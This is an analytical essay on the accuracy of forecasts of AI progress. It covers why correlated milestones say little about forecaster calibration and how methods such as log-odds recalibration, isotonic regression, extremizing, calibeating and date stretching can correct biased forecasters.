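According to Todd's review, over the previous 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

The superforecasters' weakness in the 2022 tournament does not look permanent. In the panel's 2025 surveys they mostly agreed with the experts and expected slightly less progress where the two groups differed. By spring 2026 they expected more than the experts on some questions. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks 80% of the time in 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters had also revised their views more. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.39 levels on a ten-level scale since summer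 2025, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. Superforecasters earned their reputation partly by revising their forecasts often, and a score for forecasts made in a single month does not measure that skill.

Experts' mistakes did not depend much on their profession. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, few of them statistically significant. The mix of people who agreed to take part did not seem to matter either. Only 8% of respondents worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited, but reweighting the sample to correct for such differences barely changed the results.

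Todd suggests a rule of thumb that what company leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen. Like the multiplier in the grading of AI 2027, this describes pace, but it is looser than the panel's results because leaders rarely define their terms or give probabilities. The examples listed by Murphy and colleagues include a January 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. They also include Elon Musk's view in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025. Murphy and colleagues caution that they cannot directly compare such statements with the panel's forecasts.

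Todd's rule also becomes vague for distant dates. It turns a six-month prediction into a range one year wide. If it stretched Amodei's prediction of two to three years in the same way, the date could fall anywhere from the end of 2026 to the end of 2033. The experts on the panel had reasons to discount leaders' claims, and one recalled that Musk had spent years promising self-driving cars that always disappointed. The experts were right that leaders tend to predict dates that are too early, but most of them overcorrected.

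### Whether forecasters ranked the outcomes correctly

Forecasters who expect too little progress everywhere could still know which abilities will improve fastest. The AI Digest survey allows a small test of this, because its four percentage benchmarks make six pairs. In five of the pairs, the benchmark with the higher median forecast also had the higher score at the end of 2025. The exception was Cybench, which had a lower forecast than SWE-bench Verified but finished just above it.

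The median forecast put five of the six pairs of benchmarks in the right order, but this required no foresight, because ranking the benchmarks by their starting scores would have done equally well. Five out of six would also be unremarkable for a random guess, since one in six possible orderings does at least that well.

Predicting which scores will rise most is harder. OSWorld gained 48 points from its first published starting score, compared with the 36 implied by the median forecast. Cybench gained 47 against a forecast of 27, FrontierMath 39 against 38, and SWE-bench Verified 26 against 33. The forecasts put three of the six pairs of benchmarks in the right order, as many as guessing would on average.

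This result depends on the starting scores. After the o3 announcement, the AI Digest raised two of them, to 71.7% for SWE-bench Verified and 24% for FrontierMath, and most participants answered after the announcement. Measured from the raised scores, the forecasts got five of the six pairs right. With so few benchmarks, changing two starting scores is enough to make the forecasters look like fairly good judges instead of guessers, so the survey can't establish which they were.

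Forecasters did less well at predicting which topics would change most. The median participant expected public concern about AI to grow about fivefold in 2025 and the revenue of AI companies to grow 3.4-fold. Concern rose by about half, and revenue grew almost fivefold. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made a similar error, expecting too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. A single correction would not have fixed all their forecasts, because raising every forecast would have improved the ones about AI and made the ones about hydrogen and carbon capture worse.

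Yes-or-no questions would be a better test, as long as some of the events did not happen. The three risk ratings were all raised, so no forecaster could have ranked them wrongly. The forecasting website Metaculus has a larger set of yes-or-no questions about AI, on which it reports a Brier score of 0.207. It rejects the criticism that this is close to chance, and says that its forecasts clearly beat simple baselines and that its users did even better on questions about quantities.

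Whether the Metaculus users' Brier score of 0.207 is good depends on the base rate, the share of events that happened. If half of the events happened, always forecasting the base rate would score 0.25, so the users showed some skill. If only 29% happened, it would score 0.206, so the users did no better than the base rate. Even a score clearly better than the base rate's would not show how much discrimination the users had.

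## Why few and linked milestones say little about calibration

Most of the scored forecasts of AI progress were too low, but this is weaker evidence of bad calibration than it looks, because AI milestones share a common cause, the overall pace of progress. The same few companies work on most of them, with similar methods and a shared supply of chips. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If that growth speeds up, or someone finds a better way to train models, milestones in maths, programming and computer use will all tend to arrive early. A forecaster who misjudged the pace will be wrong about most of them because of a single mistake.

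### The effective number of questions

A standard formula estimates how many independent questions a set of linked ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. The correlation is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Survey researchers use the same formula when they interview several people from one household.

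The formula comes from asking how much an average varies. If each outcome has variance v, the average of n independent outcomes has variance v/n. Linked outcomes also have a covariance of rv for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of their average rises to

(nv + n(n − 1)rv) / n² = v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The effective number of milestones is the number of independent outcomes whose average would vary as much as the average of the linked ones. For thirty milestones with a correlation of r = 0.3 between each pair, it is 30/(1 + 29 × 0.3) = 30/9.7, or about 3.

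| Average correlation | 10 milestones | 30 milestones | 100 milestones | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The effective number of questions can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between milestones, so collecting more milestones soon stops helping. With r = 0.3, a hundred milestones provide barely more information than ten, about three effective questions in either case. That is too few to fill the bins of a calibration table, and binning also introduces rounding errors.

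The 0.3 is only an illustration. Estimating r for AI milestones is hard because the past few years happened only once. r must also vary a lot between topics. It is probably high for two programming benchmarks, but may be close to zero for a maths benchmark and public concern about AI.

Suppose a forecaster gives median dates for thirty milestones, and all thirty arrive early. If the milestones are independent, a calibrated forecaster would see this with probability (1/2)^30, or about one in a billion, so it would be strong evidence that she is not calibrated. But if the pace of progress alone decided every arrival, the probability would be one in two, because a faster-than-expected pace would bring all thirty forward.

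The truth is probably in between. In a simple model, each arrival depends partly on a shared pace and partly on the milestone's own luck, and both follow bell curves. With r = 0.3, the chance that all thirty arrive early is then about one in 43. This is still evidence against her calibration, but it is only about as surprising as five or six heads in a row. (The effective number can't replace this calculation. Three independent milestones would all arrive early one time in eight, because the formula describes how much an average varies and not how likely a unanimous result is.)

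A shared surprise distorts measures of discrimination less than measures of calibration. It makes every milestone more likely to arrive in time but leaves their order mostly unchanged, unless the surprise is so large that all of them arrive.

### Luck and skill in tournaments

Separating a forecaster's skill from luck takes many questions, even when the questions are independent. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) calculates how many by comparing an ordinary forecaster with an imaginary "savant" who knows the true probability of every event.

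Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. The savant, who always says 50%, gets a Brier score of 0.25 on each question. The ordinary forecaster, who always says 60%, scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, which averages 0.26. The ten-point error therefore adds only 0.01 to the forecaster's average score, while luck moves the score up or down by 0.10 on each question. After 100 questions, the typical effect of luck on the average shrinks to 0.01, the same size as the effect of the error, and the forecaster still beats the savant 16% of the time. After 400 questions, this falls to 2%.

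Nobody knows the true probabilities, so a real tournament can only compare forecasters with each other. MacKay shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, luck shifts the gap between their average scores over N questions with a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. If they typically differ by ten percentage points, the standard deviation is at most 0.01 over 100 questions, so a gap of more than 0.02 is hard to explain by luck.

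A set of 100 questions may still be too few to identify a better forecaster, because someone whose true advantage was exactly 0.02 would show a gap larger than that only half of the time. The earlier calculation for prediction markets gave a figure of about 350 questions partly for this reason and partly because it assumed a larger typical difference of 15 points.

MacKay applies the rule to a forecasting tournament he won on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup. He scored 0.298, while giving equal odds to a win, a draw and a loss would have scored 0.333. But he beat the runner-up, who had been submitting the bookmakers' odds, by only 0.002. He concludes that he was probably lucky, and that the leading players could be ranked confidently only to within three to five places.

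The calculations above assume independent questions, and links between questions leave more to luck. With a correlation of r = 0.3 between questions, the effective number of independent questions never exceeds 3.3, so the luck in the 60% forecaster's average never falls below about 0.055, more than five times the handicap. In the simple model of a shared pace, the forecaster would beat the savant more than 40% of the time, however many milestones they both forecast. This result applies to forecasters whose errors all go in one direction. If some probabilities were too high and others too low, a change in pace would help on some questions and hurt on others, and much of the luck would cancel.

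### From one-year questions to AGI

Even if a forecaster has shown good calibration on one-year questions about benchmarks, the evidence is mixed on whether this is informative about her ten-year forecasts of AGI.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a study by Tel Aviv University researchers led by Michael Gilead, published in PNAS in October 2026. They analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, covering twelve subjects over ten years and looking ahead from a few hours to several years. Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. The study's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, adds that calibration emerges early, while information is still scarce.

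The overall result hides errors in particular subjects, including technology. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the platforms gave probabilities that were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events involving elections. Errors in opposite directions can cancel when an analyst pools the subjects.

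The PNAS study found that forecasters overestimated probabilities on technology questions, whereas most scored AI forecasts expected too little progress. Both findings can be true, because technology is a broad category and AI may differ from the rest of it. The kind of question also matters, since people can overestimate the chance that a company will release a product by June while underestimating next year's benchmark scores. Still, a forecaster who lowered all her technology probabilities because of the PNAS study would have made most of her AI forecasts worse.

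Tabarrok writes of the calibration result that one "can't beat that". Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, disagrees, because a forecaster can be well calibrated and still useless, like the one who always gives a 50% chance of rain. In his example, a betting market that gave one team a 100% chance in every game and was wrong in 1% of games would be slightly less calibrated than one that always gave 50%, but far more informative. Decker uses the Brier score instead, and finds that prediction markets consistently beat the other forecasts he compares them with, except those of sports bookmakers.

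His objection matters most for the claim about early calibration. NEWSru.co.il reports that calibration is already visible after the first quarter of a contract's life, and that accuracy improves afterwards mainly because participants get better at discrimination, meaning separating what will happen from what won't. Early forecasts can be calibrated without much foresight if people stay close to the base rate. Sports, elections and monthly economic figures all provide one, but there is none for the arrival of AGI.

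The RAND review gives several more reasons for doubt. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, and good calibration on short questions doesn't guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event. It takes the 2022 persuasion tournament as a warning, because superforecasters and experts still disagreed about AI risk after months of discussion. (Short-run accuracy in that tournament was also almost unrelated to long-run views.)

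Unlike a bet on next month's news, a bet on AGI can tie up money for many years. The market may also have so few traders that one with an interest in the outcome can move the price. Settling the bet requires a precise test, which is usually narrower and easier to pass than what people mean by AGI. This probably makes the market's dates earlier than those in surveys.

Short-term and long-term forecasts also depend on different things. A one-year benchmark forecast mostly requires extending a trend, while a ten-year forecast of AGI also depends on whether the trend lasts and whether high scores turn into ability at ordinary work. A small error about pace is easy to miss in the short run. Someone who thinks progress is 20% slower than it is will expect a milestone one year away to take 15 months, and one ten years away to take twelve and a half years.

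Muehlhauser reviewed past exercises that forecast at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much of value from them, partly because many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. Tetlock's 25-year forecasts were precise enough to score, but the specialists' advantage in forecasts about nuclear weapons did not extend to forecasts about borders. If skill did not carry over between two subjects in world politics, one should not assume that it carries over from benchmarks to AGI.

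*Long range subjective probability* (2016) recommends choosing long-range questions in a "Goldilocks zone" of difficulty, neither too hard nor too easy. Nobody could be expected to name the American president 25 years ahead, so asking would make all forecasters look hopeless. It took no special skill to see that Pakistan and North Korea were more likely than Ireland or Iceland to build nuclear weapons. Many AI questions are also too easy, including Cotra's pairs of easier and harder tasks.

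We can partly check long-range forecasts before the event by looking at how people revise them. If a group's probability for AGI by 2040 is well calibrated, later revisions to it should average out to zero. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the earlier forecasts were biased. The RAND review reports that the Metaculus community's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Surveys of AI researchers also moved to earlier dates, both for when AI will outperform people at every task and for the full automation of labour. The median date for full automation went from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey.

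The agreement between surveys, markets and models based on computing power strengthens the signal, as the review holds, but less than agreement between three independent sources would. Forecasters on Metaculus, survey respondents and modellers were all reacting to the same rapid improvement in AI systems, so their revisions are linked in the same way as the milestones. The drift toward earlier dates is good evidence that the old dates were too late, but it provides little evidence about whether the new ones are right.

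### Getting more out of few milestones

Comparing forecasters on the same questions removes part of the shared surprise, because a change in the pace of progress affects all of their scores. Suppose three people forecast ten milestones in maths and ten in robotics. AI reaches eight of the maths milestones and six of the robotics ones if progress is fast, but four and two if it is slow.

| Forecaster | Maths | Robotics | Brier score, fast progress | Brier score, slow progress |
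|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50% | 30% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| E | 30% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| F | 70% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.29 |

D and E both score much better if progress is slow, but D beats E by 0.04 either way. They expect the same number of milestones overall and disagree only about which ones, so the pace of progress doesn't affect the gap between their scores. It does affect the gap between D and F, who both think maths milestones are 20 percentage points more likely than robotics ones but disagree about the pace. F beats D by 0.08 if progress is fast and loses by 0.08 if it is slow. The same twenty questions can therefore show whether D knows more than E about the order of events, but they give only one observation on whether D or F is right about the pace.

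Metaculus uses head-to-head scoring to test AI forecasting systems, or bots, against its professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale. The difference was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points, which was statistically significant. Head-to-head scoring could detect that large gap, but it doesn't show who is ahead now.

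Forecasts for separate time periods provide new observations of the pace. Suppose a forecaster predicts ten milestones for each of three years instead of thirty for one year. If r is 0.3 within a year and 0 between years, the effective number rises from 3.1 to 8.1. If surprises persist, so that r between years is 0.2, it rises only to 3.9. She should therefore make new forecasts at the start of each year, taking the last surprise into account. If she still errs in the same direction year after year, bad luck is unlikely to be the explanation.

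Existing forecasts provide a rough version of this test. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament and in the expert panel's mid-2025 and late-2025 surveys all expected benchmark scores that were too low, over periods that barely overlap. Three unbiased groups would all forecast too low about one time in eight. The pattern suggests a bias toward low forecasts, though the three groups forecast different benchmarks and some of the misses were much larger than others.

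Conditional forecasts can separate errors about pace from errors about particular milestones. The RAND review recommends them because policymakers want to know how timelines would change under different levels of investment. They would also help with scoring. A forecaster could give one probability that AI passes a given test by the end of 2028 if training compute grows threefold a year, and another if it grows sixfold. An analyst would score only the forecast whose condition came closest to the actual growth. The forecaster would no longer be penalised for misjudging investment, though an unexpected discovery that made training more efficient could still make her forecast less accurate.

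Questions are most useful when fast and slow views of progress disagree about them. Suppose that someone who expects fast progress gives a milestone an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and someone who expects slow progress gives it 30%. If it arrives, the odds in favour of the fast view rise by a factor of 0.8/0.3, or 2.7. If it does not, they fall by a factor of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. A milestone to which both give 80% leaves the odds unchanged. The link between milestones is also less of a problem here, because most of it comes from the pace of progress, which is what the two views disagree about. Thirty early arrivals can be strong evidence that progress is fast but weak evidence that a particular forecaster was badly calibrated.

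One of the expert panel's questions came close to this ideal. The RAND review notes that a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. AI has since solved one. Forecasts of 81% and 30% therefore get Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.49, a much bigger difference than most benchmark questions produce.

The review also describes evidence that would help settle the main disagreements about AGI. Higher benchmark scores would do little to show whether current methods are enough to reach AGI, because both sides expect them. The informative test is whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle tasks that are truly new to them. The best evidence on whether AI will rapidly speed up its own development is the share of AI research that AI systems do. The review suggests that planners should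 rethink assumptions of slow progress if that share passes 50%, or if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself. Either threshold could become a yes-or-no question with a deadline, although AI companies hold most of the data needed to resolve the first.

Good questions about how quickly AI will change the economy are harder to find. Some economists expect rapid technical progress but slow economic change, so no benchmark result can distinguish their view from the view that both will be fast. Productivity statistics may not distinguish the two views soon either, since the gains from electricity took decades to appear and a few years of flat productivity would fit both.

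The choice of measurement can even reverse how a forecasting question resolves. The RAND review cites a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers using early-2025 AI tools took 19% longer to finish their work, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A forecaster who correctly predicted the measured result would have been marked wrong if the question had relied on the programmers' own estimates.

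## How to correct a forecaster who ranks well but is biased

A forecaster who puts milestones in the right order but gives them the wrong probabilities is still useful to anyone who knows how far off the probabilities usually are. Recalibration replaces the stated probabilities with corrected ones, using a rule learned from the forecaster's record. It has four steps:

1. Collect the forecaster's past forecasts and their outcomes, including the milestones that AI did not reach in time.
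2. Fit a rule that turns each stated probability into a corrected one without reversing the order of any two.
3. Apply the rule to forecasts whose outcomes nobody knows yet.
4. Score the corrected forecasts on those new outcomes only.

Because of the second step, the correction reduces miscalibration but barely changes discrimination. The fourth step is necessary because any rule looks good on the forecasts used to create it. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) followed this order in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, setting the parameters of their formulas on the first three seasons of the Good Judgment Project tournament and measuring accuracy in the fourth.

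### A straight line in log-odds

One common rule works with log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, 2.20 for 90% and −2.20 for 10%. The rule is a straight line:

corrected log-odds = intercept + slope × stated log-odds

The intercept corrects bias, and a value above 0 raises every probability. A slope above 1 spreads out probabilities that are too moderate, and a slope below 1 pulls together probabilities that are too extreme. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Analysts usually estimate both numbers by logistic regression, which picks the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

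*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* uses this line to describe novices' judgments of images of white blood cells. The novices who practised with the cautious AI had an average slope of 0.29 beforehand and 0.55 afterwards. On the fitted line, an average participant's "90%" corresponded to a probability of about 68% before the practice and 77% after it, so these novices were still far too confident.

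Forecaster A had the opposite problem. A gave 40% to ten milestones, of which nine happened, and 10% to ten others, of which one happened. The log-odds of 40% are −0.405, and the rule must turn them into 2.197, the log-odds of 90%. The log-odds of 10% are −2.197 and must stay the same. This gives

slope = (2.197 + 2.197) / (−0.405 + 2.197) = 2.45

intercept = 2.197 + 2.45 × 0.405 = 3.19

The corrected forecasts, 90% and 10%, match how often the milestones happened. Miscalibration falls from 0.125 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.09. Discrimination stays at 0.16 and AUC at 0.90, because the correction doesn't change the order of the forecasts.

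Most of the gain comes from removing the bias. If the analyst keeps the slope at 1 and fits only an intercept, the best intercept is 1.30, which raises a 40% forecast to 71% and a 10% forecast to 29%. The Brier score is then 0.126.

The fitted line also gives corrections for probabilities that A never used:

| Stated by A | Corrected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 30% | 75% |
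| 40% | 90% |
| 50% | 96% |

Only the 10% and 40% rows are based on outcomes. The others depend on the assumption that the line is straight. Drawing a straight line through the plain probabilities would be worse, since it would turn a 50% forecast into 117%.

Forecaster C sorted the milestones exactly as A did but said 20% and 10%, so C's corrected forecasts are also 90% and 10%. The main attraction of recalibration is that two people who know the same things but express them differently end up with the same forecasts. But C's line needs a slope of 5.4, which turns 15% into 58% and 25% into 98%. A casual choice between 15% and 25% would therefore change the corrected forecast by 40 percentage points.

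### Why the gain on the old record is flattering

A line with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any two points, so A's corrected score of 0.09 was guaranteed and is not evidence that the correction works.

A fairer estimate comes from removing one milestone at a time, fitting the line to the other 19, and forecasting the one left out. For each of the nine 40% milestones that happened, eight of the other nine in the group also happened, so the line forecasts 8/9 and the squared error is 0.012. For the one that did not happen, the other nine all did, so the line forecasts 100% and the squared error is 1. The 10% group has the same errors with the outcomes reversed. The average over all twenty is 0.111, which is still much better than the original forecasts' 0.215 but worse than the 0.09 from fitting the line to all twenty.

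Even this estimate assumes that the twenty outcomes are typical of what will follow. Suppose that milestones like those in A's two groups happen 80% and 20% of the time. Ten milestones from the 80% group would still produce nine or more successes 38% of the time. The corrected forecasts would then be too extreme for new milestones and would score 0.17 on average. A's original forecasts would score 0.245, so the correction would improve the score by 0.075, rather than the 0.125 it seemed to gain on the old record.

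### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression is the automatic grouping that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan used to split the Brier score. It can also serve as a correction rule, and it does not assume a straight line. Suppose a forecaster used four probabilities for five milestones each:

| Stated | Happened | Frequency | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 of 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 3 of 5 | 60% | 50% |
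| 30% | 2 of 5 | 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% |

The 20% milestones happened more often than the 30% ones, so both groups get their combined frequency of 50%. This ties the two groups, so the ranking loses some detail, but no pair reverses order.

This flexibility is a drawback when the record is short. The method turned 60% into 100% after five successes, and one failure at 100% would add a full point to the total squared error. It also can't directly correct a probability the forecaster has not used before, such as 45%, so the analyst has to interpolate. A log-odds line uses the whole record to estimate two numbers and is usually safer with a few dozen outcomes, while isotonic regression is better suited to hundreds.

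The two rules also differ when a forecaster ranks events backwards. If A's numbers were swapped, the fitted line would have a slope of −2.45 and would reverse every ranking, while isotonic regression would merge the two groups and give 50% to everything. Isotonic regression's answer is usually wiser. As Arnold and colleagues note, when observed frequencies fall as forecasts rise, practitioners routinely dismiss the pattern as an artefact.

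### Pushing averaged forecasts towards 0 or 1

An average of many people's forecasts can need correction even if each person is well calibrated. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, a paper that Tetlock co-wrote, studied a rule that pushes an average away from 50%:

corrected p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This is the log-odds line with an intercept of 0 and a slope of a. With a = 2.5, an average of 60% becomes 73%, and an average of 50% does not change.

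Baron and colleagues argue that averaged forecasts are too close to 50% partly because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right answer is 90%, a forecaster can be too high by at most 10 points but too low by as much as 90, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median avoids this problem, because equal numbers of people are too high and too low.

The other reason, which also affects the median, is that people who know they lack some of the relevant information sensibly stay closer to 50%. If a hundred people all say 60% based on different evidence, someone with all of their evidence could be much more confident.

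Baron and colleagues tested the rule on 80 two-option questions from the first year of the IARPA tournament. For each question, they split the forecasters into two halves by self-rated expertise and found the value of a that minimised the Brier score.

| Forecasts combined | Best value of a | What 70% becomes | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, more expert | 2.43 | 89% | 21% |
| Median, more expert | 1.78 | 82% | 9% |
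| Mean, less expert | 3.08 | 93% | 29% |
| Median, less expert | 2.34 | 88% | 17% |

The pattern fits both explanations. Medians need a smaller correction than means, and experts need a smaller correction than other people, presumably because they think they are missing less information. After the correction, the mean forecast of the less expert half was slightly more accurate than that of the experts.

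These gains are also somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose a and measured the improvement on the same questions. Fitting one number to 80 questions carries little risk of overfitting, and leaving out one question at a time changed a only slightly. Their decision to drop one question as misleading matters more. The mean forecast on that question was on the wrong side of 50%, and the method would have made it worse by pushing it further from 50%, so dropping the question favoured the method.

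Other work from the same tournament supports the practice. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) uses a similar formula with a single parameter, partly to avoid overfitting, and applies it to forecasts from over 1,300 experts. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that prediction markets beat the simple average of people's stated forecasts, but that team forecasts beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and better forecasters and recalibrated the result. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from recalibration.

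Pushing probabilities away from 50% can make forecasts worse when a whole group shares a bias, as forecasters of AI often have. With a = 2.5, it would turn forecaster A's 40% into 27% and 10% into 0.4%, raising the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.295. It would also have moved the superforecasters' 2022 probabilities for AI results, which averaged under 10%, even closer to zero.

*Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* proposes pushing a group's average forecast away from the group's shared starting point instead of from 50%. Each person guesses the average forecast of the others, and these guesses are used to estimate the starting point. Suppose a group starts from a shared belief that AI milestones have a 10% chance, and its average for one of them is 20%, so evidence has apparently moved people upwards. A push of strength 2.5 away from 10% gives 46%, while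 the same push away from 50% gives 3%. The method needs no past record, which is a great advantage for questions about AI. But it only strengthens what the group learned after its starting point, so if 10% was itself far too low, the corrected forecasts may still be too low.

### Calibeating

An analyst who corrects A's forecasts after all twenty outcomes are known is using information that nobody had when the forecasts were made. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) ask whether someone could make the same improvement using only what is known at the time of each forecast. "Calibeating" means beating a forecaster's Brier score by the amount of that forecaster's miscalibration.

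A simple method replaces each forecast with how often the event happened when the forecaster previously gave the same number. If it has rained on 40% of the days for which a forecaster said 70%, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%. The correction then changes slightly with each new outcome.

Suppose A's ten 40% milestones came up in sequence and only the fourth failed. The first forecast stays at 40%, since there is no record yet. The second, third and fourth become 100%, because every earlier milestone happened, and the fourth scores 1, the worst possible Brier score. The later forecasts become 75%, 80%, 83% and so on up to 89%. If only the fourth of the ten 10% milestones happened, the Brier score for all twenty is 0.136. That is worse than the 0.09 possible with hindsight but much better than A's own 0.215. Depending on when the two exceptions come, the score ranges from 0.12 to 0.21, so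 in this example the method beats A in any order.

Foster and Hart prove that something like this always happens in the long run, whatever the events and forecasts are, and even if an opponent chooses both to make the method fail. If a forecaster uses k different probabilities over N forecasts, the method's Brier score exceeds the score available with hindsight by at most

(k/N) × (ln(N/k) + 1)

For a forecaster who uses two probabilities, this limit is 0.33 after 20 forecasts, 0.10 after 100 and 0.014 after 1,000. With twenty milestones, the limit is larger than A's miscalibration of 0.125, so the guarantee is useless, although the method happened to work. With ten probabilities, the limit is still 0.33 after 100 forecasts. As with Murphy's split, an analyst must first round the forecasts of anyone who rarely repeats a probability.

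Calibeating uses the stated number only as a label, so the label could be a word. It would work just as well on someone who sorts predictions into "likely" and "unlikely" without giving probabilities, which would suit many public claims about AI.

But the method works only if each outcome is known before the next forecast. If a forecaster publishes twenty probabilities in January 2027, all for the end of 2028, the method can't improve any of them. It works much better on short questions that close throughout the year.

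### Stretching predicted dates

The natural correction for dates is to multiply each predicted wait by the same factor. To estimate the factor, an analyst divides the actual wait by the predicted wait for each past milestone and takes a typical value of that ratio. Leaving out milestones that have not arrived makes the factor too small. Multiplying keeps the milestones in their predicted order, as long as all the waits start from the same day.

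Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is a stretch of this kind. Developments they expected in six months took six to 18 months, so the factor is between one and three. The early grading of AI 2027 gives another stretch factor. If progress runs at 65% of the predicted pace, the factor is 1/0.65, or 1.54, and a development predicted to take 12 months takes about 18.

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the 65% figure to correct their own April 2025 scenario, in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. That period started 21 months after publication and ended about 33 months after. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. This correction assumes that progress will keep lagging the forecast as much as it has so far. They doubted that because they expected growth in computing power and in the research workforce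 to slow, so they made a second adjustment, using a model that included the slowdown, which put the period between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Most forecasters of AI need a factor below one, because they expected milestones too late. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a median wait of four years and an 80% range of two to eight, and past milestones have taken 60% of the predicted time. The corrected median is 2.4 years and the range is 1.2 to 4.8. Multiplying by the factor leaves the range just as wide in proportion, so it doesn't correct overconfidence. If too few past milestones fell inside their ranges, the analyst has to widen the range as a separate step. Doubling its width on a logarithmic scale would give 0.6 to 9.6 years. The factor corresponds to the intercept in the log-odds line, and the widening corresponds to the slope.

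### When correction fails

The most common obstacle is a short record. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites research finding that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgments. In *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, Hanea and Nane (2019) used forecasts by 150 people on 155 geopolitical questions, collected over four years. Only 39 people had answered 25 or more questions, and nobody had answered more than 96. Hanea and Nane compared three ways of scoring calibration from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and found the scores hard to interpret below about 25 questions. One person with 15 answers scored above 0.9 on all three, even though the stated probabilities matched the outcomes badly.

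The shortage of data is worse for AI milestones, because thirty linked milestones may provide only about as much information as three independent ones. Some records do not allow a fit at all. For example, all four AI events that the 2022 tournament's forecasters were scored on happened, so the best-fitting intercept is infinite and the correction would turn every future forecast into 100%.

When the record is short, an analyst can apply part of the correction instead of all of it. Moving A's intercept and slope halfway from their neutral values of 0 and 1 to the fitted ones gives an intercept of 1.60 and a slope of 1.73, which turns 40% into 71% and leaves 10% at 10%. The table compares the expected Brier scores on new milestones in two cases. In the first, the new milestones happen as often as the old ones did. In the second, A's original 40% and 10% were right, and a period of fast progress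 made them look too low.

| Correction | Old frequencies continue | A was right all along |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.215 | 0.165 |
| Half | 0.108 | 0.213 |
| Full | 0.090 | 0.290 |

Applying half the correction captures about 85% of the possible gain and risks less than 40% of the possible loss. The best fraction depends on the number of independent outcomes in the record, but with only a few, it is usually more than zero and less than the full correction.

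A single correction also fails when the bias differs by topic, as it did between AI and climate technology in the 2022 tournament. The bias can also differ within AI. Todd's benchmark forecasts were much too low, but he thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Raising all his forecasts because of the benchmarks could therefore make the revenue forecast worse. Fitting a separate rule for each topic avoids this mistake but leaves even fewer outcomes to fit each rule.

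A correction factor learned on one topic can give absurd results on another. AI solved a famous maths problem in about 6% of the time that surveyed AI researchers had predicted. In 2023, researchers in the same series of surveys predicted that AI would outperform people at every task 24 years later. Multiplying those 24 years by 6% would have moved the forecast to early 2025.

Even a well-estimated correction goes out of date when the pace of progress changes. Stretching the timeline of AI 2027 to match its February grading put the start of the takeoff in late 2027. At the August estimate of 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, the same calculation gives a date between March and October 2027. A correction fitted during a slow period will be wrong for a fast one, and vice versa.

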